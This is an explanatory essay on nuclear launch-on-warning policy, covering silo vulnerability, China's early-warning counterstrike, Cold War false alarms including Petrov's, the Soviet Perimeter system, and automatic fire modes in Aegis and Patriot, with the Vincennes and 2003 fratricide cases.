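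But a silo absorbs warheads whether or not its missile has left, provided the attacker thinks the missile is still inside. The argument is therefore a reason to keep silos, but it gives much less support to a plan to launch their missiles within half an hour. Defenders of early launch can answer that the possibility of such a launch adds to the attacker's doubts, because 800 warheads might land on empty silos. Critics add that the strikes would harm people who live near the silos and downwind of them.

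Better sensors might eventually find the submarines. The Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), an annual report to Congress, says China has more than 500 satellites capable of surveillance and reconnaissance and has become better at detecting American aircraft carriers. But satellites are a greater threat to carriers and missile trucks, which are on the surface, than to submarines. No public evidence suggests that any state can follow all the American submarines on patrol. An attacker would have to find and sink them almost simultaneously, because sinking them one at a time over several weeks would give the president warning and time. The risk is more serious for Britain, which may have only one submarine at sea.

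### De-alerting and American guidance

A state can also remove the deadline by making its missiles slower to fire. Proposals for de-alerting include piling large barriers on silo lids, removing batteries or guidance units, disabling the firing switches, and storing warheads away from the missiles. Satellites or inspectors could monitor some of these changes, such as barriers on lids. A stricter proposal would require that every weapon take at least 24 hours to return to alert, which would make launch on warning impossible.

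Taking nuclear weapons off alert has a precedent. In 1991, as the Cold War was ending, President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert, along with the older Minuteman II missiles that the United States was about to retire. Soviet President Mikhail Gorbachev responded by taking about 500 land-based missiles off alert. The two governments did this in weeks, without a treaty.

The Obama administration worried about a race to put missiles back on alert. Such a race would be most dangerous if both sides had only silo missiles, because whoever finished first could destroy the other's force while it was still disabled. The race matters less to a country with several hundred warheads at sea. Submarines are difficult to de-alert, since a crew can't easily separate warheads from missiles under water, although the boats could patrol out of range of their targets. Another objection to de-alerting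 is that the command system may collapse after an attack, before anyone has made the surviving missiles ready.

American guidance has moved slightly in the same direction without changing the missiles. In 2013 Obama told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack in its plans, on the grounds that a surprise disarming attack had become very unlikely. He kept the ability to launch under attack, as did the Biden administration in its 2022 review. The second Trump administration published no review in its first year.

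Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads worldwide were still on high alert in January 2026, nearly all of them American or Russian. Daryl Kimball heads the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), he asks the nuclear states to move away from prompt retaliation and adds a newer reason to do so, which is that military AI will further shorten the time people have for judgment. He also complains that Washington has not engaged constructively with either Russia or China on nuclear matters since New START expired.

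### Whether to replace the silo missiles

Silo missiles are the main reason for the deadline, and the United States plans to build new ones. Sentinel, the replacement for Minuteman III, is at least four years late and about 81 percent over its original projected cost. It is part of a programme of new missiles, bombers and submarines that will cost at least $516 billion to acquire and another $430 billion to operate, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs*.

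William Perry, defence secretary under President Clinton, argued in 2016 that the United States should retire its silo missiles without replacing them. He thought they were among the most dangerous weapons in the arsenal, because a false alarm could push a president into launching them.

Defenders of the silos argue that without them, an attacker could concentrate on three bomber bases, two submarine bases and a handful of command posts. A much smaller nuclear power might manage that, and some planners worry that conventional weapons could do part of it. The submarines at sea would survive and could retaliate, so the disagreement is partly about whether an enemy leader would expect them to. A president might hesitate to fire 650 warheads in response to an attack on seven or eight places, whereas an attack on 400 silos would leave no doubt about the scale of the war.

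The government could also have kept the old missiles. Kristensen and Korda say that it dismissed apparently viable and potentially far cheaper alternatives before it approved Sentinel. Minuteman III was supposed to retire in the mid-2030s, but because of the delays it will now serve until at least 2050 anyway. Unless a president retires the missiles early or changes the plans for using them, American leaders will face the silo deadline until the middle of the century, with or without Sentinel.

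The submarine force has problems too. The first new Columbia-class boat is about 17 months late and won't go on patrol before 2031, and the Navy may have to extend the service of up to five current boats. These problems strengthen the case for having more than one kind of force, but they don't show that one of them has to be ready to launch on warning.

### China's move towards early-warning counterstrike

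For decades China was the leading example of a nuclear state that expected to absorb an attack before retaliating. In peacetime it stored its warheads apart from its missiles and launchers, and it had procedures for assembling them in a crisis. It promised never to use nuclear weapons first. It could have retaliated days after an attack with a few surviving missiles, hidden in tunnels or on trucks, so it had little use for early warning.

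Since 2022 the Pentagon has judged that China is adopting launch on warning, under the name "early warning counterstrike". Its 2025 report, quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*, judged that China "probably made progress" towards the capability in 2024 and would keep refining it and training for it through the decade.

China has at least three early-warning satellites, according to the Pentagon assessments that Kristensen and Korda summarise. The satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can probably confirm the satellite report, which would give China the two-sensor confirmation that the United States and Russia use. President Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping China to build a missile-warning system.

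In 2021, independent researchers found three large fields of new missile silos in China in commercial satellite images. *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that the Pentagon thinks China has "likely loaded" more than 100 of these silos with DF-31-class missiles, and that they are "very likely intended" for early-warning counterstrike. These missiles use solid fuel, so crews don't have to fuel them before launch.

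China's missile force now also keeps some units at heightened readiness and practises rapid launches, aiming to fire before enemy missiles reach its positions. Erickson (2025), the China specialist Andrew Erickson's summary of the report, lists rapid launches in December 2024 among its most significant disclosures. In 2021 the Chinese army's newspaper ran an article about a drill. Its headline was a question about whether getting the missile away counted as a victory if the whole crew "died". In a 2013 textbook, the army's Academy of Military Science wrote that China could fire after confirming a nuclear attack and before the warheads arrived, and that this was consistent with its promise not to strike first.

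Most of the numbers nevertheless come from one government, which hedges them. Press accounts of the report repeat its figures without confirming them. War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, notes that much of the report's data stops in late 2024 or early 2025. Beijing has not announced a launch-on-warning policy, and it reaffirmed its no-first-use promise in a white paper of November 2025. That promise doesn't rule out launching on warning, because a country that does so believes the other side has already fired. If the warning is false, it has struck first by mistake.

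The new silos could also be meant to absorb an attack, much as American supporters of silos say theirs do. There are about 300 of them, and an attacker who didn't know which ones held missiles would have to aim at all of them, using some 600 warheads. But the 100 or so loaded silos would fare no better than American ones. With two warheads aimed at each and *p* at 0.8, about four would survive. A government that puts missiles in silos therefore has a strong reason to want the option of firing them early, and satellites, radars and launch drills would be an expensive addition to a force meant only to absorb warheads. The evidence supports the claim that China is building the capability to fire early, but it is weaker on whether China's leaders have decided to use it.

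If China's remaining steps take as long as the American ones in Blair's timetable, its leaders would have no more time to decide than an American president. No public source establishes how long the Chinese steps take or who would be on the call.

This timing doesn't matter while the warheads are in storage, because fitting them to missiles takes far longer than an incoming missile's flight. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China may have about 34 of its 620 warheads deployed with its forces, and they stress how uncertain this is. They know of no public evidence that the missiles in the new silos are armed, though they think some may be during exercises. Satellite pictures can show a silo and its loading vehicle, but not whether the missile inside has a warhead.

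## 1977–1995: ten-minute missiles, false alarms and the Soviet Perimeter system

During the 1970s the warheads aimed at missile silos became much more accurate. By the early 1980s the Soviet Union had 308 SS-18s, very large missiles whose later versions carried up to ten warheads each, enough for about 3,080 warheads. The United States had 1,054 silos, so the Soviet Union could aim two warheads at each and keep more than 900 in reserve. If every warhead had an 80 percent chance of destroying its target, about 42 silos would survive. American warheads were improving too, and the Soviet Union had more to lose because it kept most of its warheads in silos.

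Submarines cut the warning time further. According to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified records, American satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' notice of a missile attack, about twice as much as the Thule radars. Radars for detecting submarine launches off the American coast gave three to seven minutes.

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to tell him that a submarine had apparently fired a missile from off the coast of Oregon. In the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he recalls wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". Senators Hart and Goldwater, who investigated the warning system, traced the false alarm to a radar that had picked up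 an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), also pointed out that submarine missiles could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts, leaving the country dependent on whichever aircraft had taken off in time.

### Pershing II

In December 1979 NATO decided to put 108 Pershing II missiles in West Germany, in response to the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile that could hit any target in Western Europe. The first Pershings arrived in late 1983.

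The CIA's *Answer on Pershing II* (1982), a memo to the agency's acting director, explains why the missile worried the Soviet government. Soviet radars on the Polish border would first detect it eight to ten minutes before impact, which the memo calls "essentially useless" as warning. The warhead could steer as it came down and was accurate enough to destroy buried command centres.

Sources disagree about whether the missile could reach Moscow. The CIA gave its nominal range as 1,800 km, as does Mentzer in a history published by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The bases in south-western Germany were roughly 2,000 km from Moscow, so a missile with that range would have fallen about 200 km short. But according to the CIA memo, the contractor had originally claimed a potential range of 2,500 km, and the Soviets knew this. *The Pershing Missile*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which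 absorbed the manufacturer, gives 1,500 miles, or about 2,400 km. A missile flies farther with a lighter warhead, and Soviet planners could not inspect the warhead, so they had reason to assume the missile could reach Moscow.

The 108 Pershings carried one warhead each, far too few to destroy the Soviet Union's roughly 1,400 missile silos. They mainly threatened the people and bunkers needed to order a launch. By Blair's figures, the American chain takes 20 minutes, not counting the president's thinking time. If the Soviet chain took as long, a Pershing would have landed before the chain was half complete.

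The CIA memo predicted that Moscow would try either to negotiate the missiles away or to put the United States in a similar position. Moscow did both. In November 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, announced that his country would deploy missiles at sea to match the new threat. A 1987 treaty abolished the Pershing II and the SS-20, but submarines could still fire from close range.

### Firing before the orders stop

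A decapitation attack is meant to kill leaders, or cut their links to their forces, before they can order a response. Fear of such an attack gave both governments a reason to fire early, while their leaders were alive and the links still worked.

In the late 1970s the United States added a launch-under-attack option to its war plan. Odom argued against it in a 1979 memorandum, since published by the National Security Archive. He thought the warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that the silos were under attack, and he complained that the American missiles would hit Soviet silos that were already empty. Blair later argued that the option weakened the older safeguard of confirming that an attack was in progress or had already happened.

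The Soviet Union had another reason to fire early. Most of its submarines were usually in port, and its bombers were not on alert. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* explains that there would be no chance to ready them after a surprise attack, so the forces already on alert, mostly missiles in silos, would have to carry out the entire response.

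Launching early makes sense only if the warning is right. Four well-known alarms from these years were wrong.

### November 1979: a simulated attack on the live displays

American officers filtered warnings through three kinds of conference call, and Hart and Goldwater counted how often they used each one:

| Conference | Who took part | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers at four command posts | 1,544 | 2,159 |
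| Missile display, possible threat | The same officers | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | The president and all senior officials | 0 | 0 |

One of the threat assessment conferences in 1980 involved real missiles. In March a Soviet submarine crew fired four from near the Kuril Islands as a training exercise, and the projected path of one covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers closed the conference after five minutes, according to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980).

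On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon falsely showed about 1,400 incoming Soviet missiles. Earlier false warnings had often looked odd, but this one looked like an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and silos (Wright, 2015, *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*). Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft left without him.

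According to declassified records, test software that simulated an attack got into the live warning display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure. The popular account, in which a technician loaded the wrong tape, is simpler than what the records describe. NORAD had previously asked for a separate computer for tests, but the request was refused for lack of money.

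Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained to Carter how the staff had caught the error, in a report that Odom forwarded to Brzezinski (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). SAC and the Pentagon received some sensor data directly as well as through NORAD, and within a minute officers there noticed that the two sources disagreed. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars had found no submarine missiles, although NORAD's screen showed more than 200. Brown wrote that the officers judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says it took eight minutes for NORAD to be confident that the attack was false, perhaps because it measures from an earlier point. If the submarine missiles had been real, the first might have landed in 10 to 15 minutes.

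Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered a higher alert for the nuclear forces. Although Brown had a motive to reassure the president, his report was secret and admitted other mistakes, so his version seems more reliable on this point.

He also promised that the error could not happen again. By March 1980 U.S. Department of Defense officials were correcting two more errors with test data, though these caused no false alert.

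Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev sent Carter a message calling the November alarm "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the message as the opening of a propaganda campaign. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on the Soviet Union, took it more seriously, writing that such alerts were not rare and that the government's complacency disturbed him.

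### June 1980: a 46-cent chip

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's screen falsely showed two missiles launched from submarines. The number soon rose to 200, and within two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's memo to Carter, records that six minutes after the first false report, SAC's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles. After 12 minutes the Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine missiles, and then 220 land-based ones that had supposedly already landed.

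The probable cause was a faulty 46-cent computer chip. NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a test message in the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos.

Duty officers suspected a false alarm from the start. Their display boards also showed the sensors' own readings, which were blank. The numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and SAC and the Pentagon saw different numbers. NORAD's screen, which got its data by another route, showed no attack.

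Even so, it took 32 minutes to end the conference, longer than the flight of a submarine missile. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had ruled out an attack, because its crew was following the procedure for a threat assessment. The fault recurred on 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. Software installed to catch the fault did not catch it immediately, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

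The most famous story about these alarms comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who worked on Carter's national security staff. In his account, Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski, who believed the president had three to seven minutes to decide, was a minute from calling him when Odom reported that the other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dated this to November 1979 when it published its documents in 2012, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The 3 a.m. call fits the June date, and 2,200 is close to the 2,020 on SAC's screen that night. But Gates blames exercise tapes, which fits November, so the story may combine the two alarms. Whichever night it was, the president was not told of the warning until people knew it was false.

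Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because trained people judged the data at every step and only they could order a response. But they asked whether the same officers would have recognised a real attack that began in the middle of a stream of false data. Brown also worried that repeated false alarms might lead someone to ignore a true one. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and raise their own, setting off a chain reaction. An official said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good.

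SAC's duty officer had been required to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. Under new rules, he first had to compare NORAD's data with the data coming directly from the sensors, under most conditions. NORAD stopped putting missile numbers in its test messages and installed a screen that showed what it was sending to everyone else. The two senators also recommended keeping the job of deciding whether the country was under attack separate from the job of responding.

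### What Petrov could decide

On the night of 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, the Soviet warning satellites' ground station near Moscow. Shortly after midnight the computers reported one missile launched from the United States, and then four more. Petrov concluded that the alarm was false. Investigators later found that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had lined up with a satellite's view of the American missile fields. Engineers reduced the risk by cross-checking warnings against a satellite in a different orbit.

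Soviet radars could not see past the horizon, so Petrov had nothing to compare with the satellite report for the first part of a missile's half-hour flight. He later gave several reasons for his decision. He had been taught to expect a first strike of hundreds of missiles, so five made no sense. The satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it. The radars still showed nothing after several minutes.

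Petrov's judgement that the alarm was false depended partly on luck. If the reflections had produced 200 false missiles instead of five, he would have lost his best reason for doubt.

Petrov's job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and accounts differ on how and when he did so. He had no weapons to launch and no authority to order anyone else to fire, though many retellings suggest that he refused to launch a counterattack. That decision belonged to the country's leaders. If Petrov had called the attack genuine, the General Staff would still have seen only five missiles and no radar confirmation, and might well have waited.

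Petrov's report still mattered. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, the Pershings were about to arrive, and Andropov was gravely ill and deeply suspicious of Washington. Blair described the Soviet system at the time as geared to expect an attack and thought this was the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war. Petrov kept a false warning from reaching frightened people with an official endorsement, though nobody can show that they would have acted on it. Most of what is publicly known comes from interviews that he and his former commander gave years later.

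### January 1995: the Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from the coast of northern Norway to study the northern lights. The rocket looked to Russian radar operators like a Trident missile fired by an American submarine. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews.

Blair and two colleagues wrote in 1997 that a missile fired from those waters could have hit Moscow within 15 minutes. By their account, the separation of the rocket's stages made it look like several missiles. After about eight minutes, senior officers determined that the rocket was heading out to sea. That was only a few minutes before they would have had to respond to a real attack.

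President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The briefcase let him talk to his commanders as well as authorise a launch, so using it does not mean that he considered launching. Specialists have doubted that the episode was as dangerous as it sounded, and Yeltsin, who was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya, may have had reasons to dramatise it. But it appears to have been the first false alarm to reach a head of state before it was resolved.

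The four alarms compare as follows:

| Alarm | Cause | Flight time if the attack had been real | What exposed it | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Test software on live displays | 10–15 minutes for the submarine missiles | Satellites and radars showed nothing | A second source, required by the system's design |
| June 1980 | Faulty chip | 10–15 minutes for the submarine missiles | Blank sensors and inconsistent numbers | A second source, with officers' judgement |
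| September 1983 | Sunlight on clouds | About 30 minutes | Too few missiles, no radar report | One person's judgement |
| January 1995 | Unannounced rocket, as far as the crews knew | Up to 15 minutes | The radars followed it out to sea | The same sensors, given more time |

The 1995 check is the most vulnerable to shorter flight times. The Russian officers had no second kind of sensor to consult, so they had to watch the rocket until its direction was clear. That took about eight minutes, nearly all the warning time they would have had against a Pershing II.

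### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, so that it could retaliate even if a first strike destroyed its leadership. The Soviet rocket forces had started in 1959 with a simple command system borrowed from the artillery, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2020). A later system called Signal, begun in 1967, let headquarters send any of 30 prepared orders, but it could not work if headquarters had been destroyed. Perimeter became operational in January 1985. Pershing II probably made the project more urgent but cannot have prompted it, since development of Perimeter had started in 1974, five years before NATO decided to deploy the missile.

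The fullest public description comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had helped to perfect it. He described it to the journalist Nicholas Thompson, and Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, sets out roughly this sequence:

1. In a crisis, a senior official switches the system on. Until then it is semi-dormant.
2. The system monitors seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs that nuclear weapons have exploded on Soviet territory.
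3. If it detects explosions, it checks whether it still has a link to the General Staff. If the link works and no further signs of attack appear for somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, it assumes that someone is alive to decide and shuts down.
4. If the link is dead, authority to launch passes to the duty officers in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
5. If the officers decide to go ahead, they launch command rockets. These carry radio transmitters instead of warheads, and as they cross the country they broadcast launch orders to the missiles that are left.

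So the command rockets fly only if four conditions hold at once:

Launch = activated by leaders AND explosions detected AND no link to the General Staff AND the bunker crew acts

The American equivalent of step 5 was a set of Minuteman missiles carrying transmitters, but no sensors controlled who could use them. Perimeter's third and fourth steps resemble Eisenhower's predelegation to SAC's commander, except that the commander decided for himself whether the president was out of reach, and Perimeter automated that decision.

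Former Soviet officials have disagreed about how automatic Perimeter was. In interviews with an American defence contractor in the early 1990s, General Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces, described a system that would launch every missile automatically once leaders had turned it on. General Andrian Danilevich of the General Staff said that the military had considered automatic triggers but rejected them as too dangerous. Viktor Surikov, a senior missile engineer, said that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev had turned down the automatic design on Korobushin's advice. Vitaly Katayev, who worked on arms policy for the Communist Party's leadership, said that the system was operational but not completely automatic.

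These accounts can be partly reconciled if the Soviet Union designed a fully automatic version, dropped it, and built one with a crew. Yarynich's description and David Hoffman's research for *The Dead Hand*, the standard history, both support this. Hoffman puts three officers in the bunker, a buried concrete sphere. The command rockets are well established, since the Soviet Union flew them in seven tests between 1979 and 1986. Accounts of the sensor network and the exact timings rely on a few recollections, and claims about where the bunker is or whether the system can monitor military radio traffic are speculation.

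### Whether Perimeter gave leaders time

Yarynich, quoted by Thompson, said that the system would "remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military". A Soviet leader who received an ambiguous warning could switch it on and wait. Nothing would happen if the warning was false and no explosions followed, but if it was true, Soviet forces would retaliate even if he was dead. He could reverse this step, much as SAC could recall bombers it had sent up before anyone had decided to attack.

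This would also explain why the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, even though a threat deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. Soviet officials feared that the United States would find a way to disable the system. Thompson, quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), thinks a more interesting reason is that the Soviets built Perimeter partly "to deter themselves". The system could calm Soviet leaders without the United States knowing about it.

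The argument holds for only one of the two deadlines a Soviet leader faced. He no longer had to give the order before a missile hit Moscow, but to save the silo missiles he still had to launch them before they were hit. Warrior Maven quotes General Viktor Yesin, who ran the rocket forces' main staff in the 1990s, making this point. He said that by the time Perimeter works, Russia "will have little left", because it can fire only the missiles that survive the first attack.

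The Soviet General Staff also seems to have expected to fire early, since Danilevich cited better early warning and faster missile launches as reasons why automatic triggers had become unnecessary. In 2018 Yesin said that Perimeter had been modernised and was still working. In the same interview, according to Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*, he said that if the United States again put missiles in Europe, Russia would have to abandon retaliation and plan to strike first. This suggests that Perimeter did not relieve the pressure of short flight times.

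There is also no known case of a leader using Perimeter as Yarynich described. It was not yet in service on the night of Petrov's alarm, and accounts of the Norwegian rocket mention Yeltsin's briefcase but not Perimeter. The claim that it calmed leaders comes largely from people who worked on the system or were close to it, and Russia has not declassified documents that would settle the question.

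Waiting with Perimeter switched on had its own risk. A nuclear accident or a single stray warhead, combined with a communications failure, could meet the sensor conditions without a general war. The officers in the bunker would then be the last safeguard, with nobody to call and little information beyond the system's own indicators. They would have the authority to refuse but might have no grounds to do so, in which case their decision point would be only nominal.

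In 2025 the former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to Perimeter in a public quarrel with Donald Trump, who responded by saying that he had moved two nuclear submarines. Some American writers have proposed building a similar system.

### The steps that changed hands

In 1995, warning crews in both countries still decided whether an alarm was real, and American crews now had to compare two sources before bombers started their engines. Leaders still chose whether to retaliate, but an attack by a Pershing II missile or a submarine close to the coast left them ten minutes or less for every step from warning to launch, and perhaps no time to think.

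Only the Soviet leaders set up a system to hand over that choice if a machine detected that they were out of contact, and they had to switch it on first. The missile crews may no longer have had a role in launching. Blair said in 1993 that many missiles in silos and on trucks could be fired automatically on a signal from the command rockets. If so, once Moscow was destroyed, only the officers in the bunker could have stopped a launch.

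## From 1980: air and missile defence, where automatic engagement was accepted

A submarine force can survive an attack, but one anti-ship missile may sink a warship, so the crew has to destroy the missile after it appears and before it hits. Since 1980, navies and armies have let machines fire in such situations without a person approving each shot.

### Seconds from the horizon

Many anti-ship missiles fly a few metres above the waves, where the curve of the Earth hides them until they are close. The distance at which a ship's radar can first detect one is roughly:

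Distance in km = 4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height), with both heights in metres

An antenna 20 metres up detects a missile flying at a height of 4 metres when it is about 27 km away. At 300 metres per second, just under the speed of sound, the missile hits 90 seconds later. A supersonic missile flying at 900 metres per second hits in 30 seconds.

The crew can't spend all that time deciding. Suppose the captain wants to stop the missile at least 5 km from the ship, using an interceptor that averages 750 metres per second. The interceptor needs about seven seconds to cover that distance, so it must launch by the time the slower missile is 7 km away, or the faster one 11 km away. If the radar and computers take ten seconds to confirm the track and prepare the launch, a person has just under a minute to decide about the slower missile and about eight seconds for the faster one. If four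 of the faster missiles arrive together, the person has about two seconds for each.

Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy began fitting to its ships in 1980, is the last defence if the interceptors miss. Its effective range is about 1.5 km, which the slower missile covers in five seconds and the faster one in less than two.

In May 1987 an Iraqi jet mistakenly fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf. The crew had tracked the jet but did not detect the missiles until a lookout saw one coming. The ship's Phalanx gun was on standby and never fired, and 37 sailors died.

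### Approval and veto

Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, distinguish "management by consent" (human in the loop), in which the machine waits for a person to agree, from "management by exception" (human on the loop), in which it goes ahead unless a person objects. The crews of Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot can choose either mode.

Phalanx finds, tracks and assesses targets by itself. In manual mode an operator must then order it to fire. In automatic mode it fires at anything that meets its criteria, mainly speed and a course towards the ship, unless the crew has switched on a "hold fire" setting.

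Aegis links the radars, computers and missiles of American cruisers and destroyers. P. W. Singer's book *Wired for War* (2009) lists four modes. In semi-automatic mode, people work with the system to decide when and at what to shoot. In "automatic special" mode, people set priorities, such as bombers before fighters, and the computer decides how to carry them out. In automatic mode, the system works without people but keeps them informed. In "casualty" mode, it does whatever seems best to save the ship. Crews also enter rules in advance that tell the computer how to treat different kinds of tracks, so they may have made part of the decision days before a target appears.

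Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile system, has two modes. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that in semi-automatic mode it will not fire until an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort an interceptor in flight. An engineer told Hawley that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that was briefly in service in the 1970s. Safeguard's computer was supposed to fight at the edge of space during a nuclear war, where there would be few friendly aircraft to hit and commanders would accept almost any risk. Patriot operates lower down, among airliners and its own side's jets.

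When the Army fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews faced Iraqi ballistic missiles that flew too fast for an operator to manage each engagement. After the war, the Army was confident in the automatic mode, reduced its crews' training and experience, and ignored a paper Hawley wrote in 1992 warning of trouble.

### The Vincennes, 1988

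On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus climbing out of Bandar Abbas on its way to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, which the U.S. Department of Defense published as *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). He could compare the crew's recollections with the ship's data tapes.

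| | What the ship's computers recorded | What the crew believed or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | A steady climb to 13,500 feet | Descending; 7,800 feet in the ship's later report |
| Speed | About 380 knots | Increasing; 445 knots in the later report |
| Identification signal | A civilian code only | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Course | Inside the 20-mile-wide civilian air corridor | Off the usual airliner track and moving to attack |

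The identification error came from a separate device that a crew member used to query aircraft. He left it aimed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds after the Airbus had taken off, and it probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. He announced an F-14, and another sailor typed that label onto the large display in front of the captain. The tapes indicate that the computer held the correct data and the crew added the wrong label. This conflicts with Singer's book, in which the computer presented the airliner as a fighter and nobody dared to question it.

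Captain William Rogers was also fighting Iranian gunboats. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply that books fell off the desks. He learned of the aircraft about 3 minutes 40 seconds before he decided to fire, although General George Crist, who reviewed the findings, thought he really had less than a minute to decide. Rogers had told his superiors that he would shoot at 20 nautical miles, but he waited until about 10, partly because the aircraft was giving off no radar signals. One officer called out that it might be an airliner, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

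The first reports that the aircraft was descending came in the last 20 to 30 seconds. A sailor kept announcing a falling altitude while his console showed a rising one. Navy medical specialists suggested that he had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The captain's air-defence adviser passed the reports on without looking at the readout in front of him. The large display could not show altitude.

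The reviewing officers disagreed about how much this mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, doubted that it was decisive, since an attacker could also have been climbing. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer's data alone. The Navy was investigating itself, but the crew of a nearby frigate, the Sides, also recorded a climbing aircraft with a civilian code, and the frigate's captain judged that the aircraft was not a threat.

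Rogers had the authority to wait, and his ship's computer had the facts he needed, but he got them through excited people who already believed they were under attack. That doesn't show that the computer should have made the decision, because Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and the crew had labelled the Airbus "unknown, assumed enemy" as it left the coast. An automatic rule to fire at any aircraft with that label that kept approaching and did not answer warnings would have killed the same people.

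Fogarty recommended adding altitude to the large display, making the identification device follow the selected aircraft automatically, and including airliners in training. He also asked for research on stress in combat. Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci announced new displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Nobody faced discipline, and Carlucci withdrew a letter of censure that Crist had issued to the adviser. Crowe's early public account had repeated the crew's mistake by describing an aircraft diving at more than 500 miles an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

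### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews fired at all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. They certainly hit eight and probably hit the ninth. They also shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three airmen. Friendly aircraft made up two of the 11 engagements, or 18 percent, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable when it reviewed the crews' performance.

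The system had classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar, and the crew was allowed to fire in self-defence. Afterwards commanders ordered launchers to standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing until someone had checked again. The order created a new decision point, which failed within days.

Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the engagement at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer only wanted to prepare. But the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode, and returning a launcher to ready allowed it to fire, which it did at once. The interceptor switched on its own seeker, found no missile, and hit the F-18.

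The officer either did not know or had forgotten what the order would do, so nobody consciously decided to fire. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

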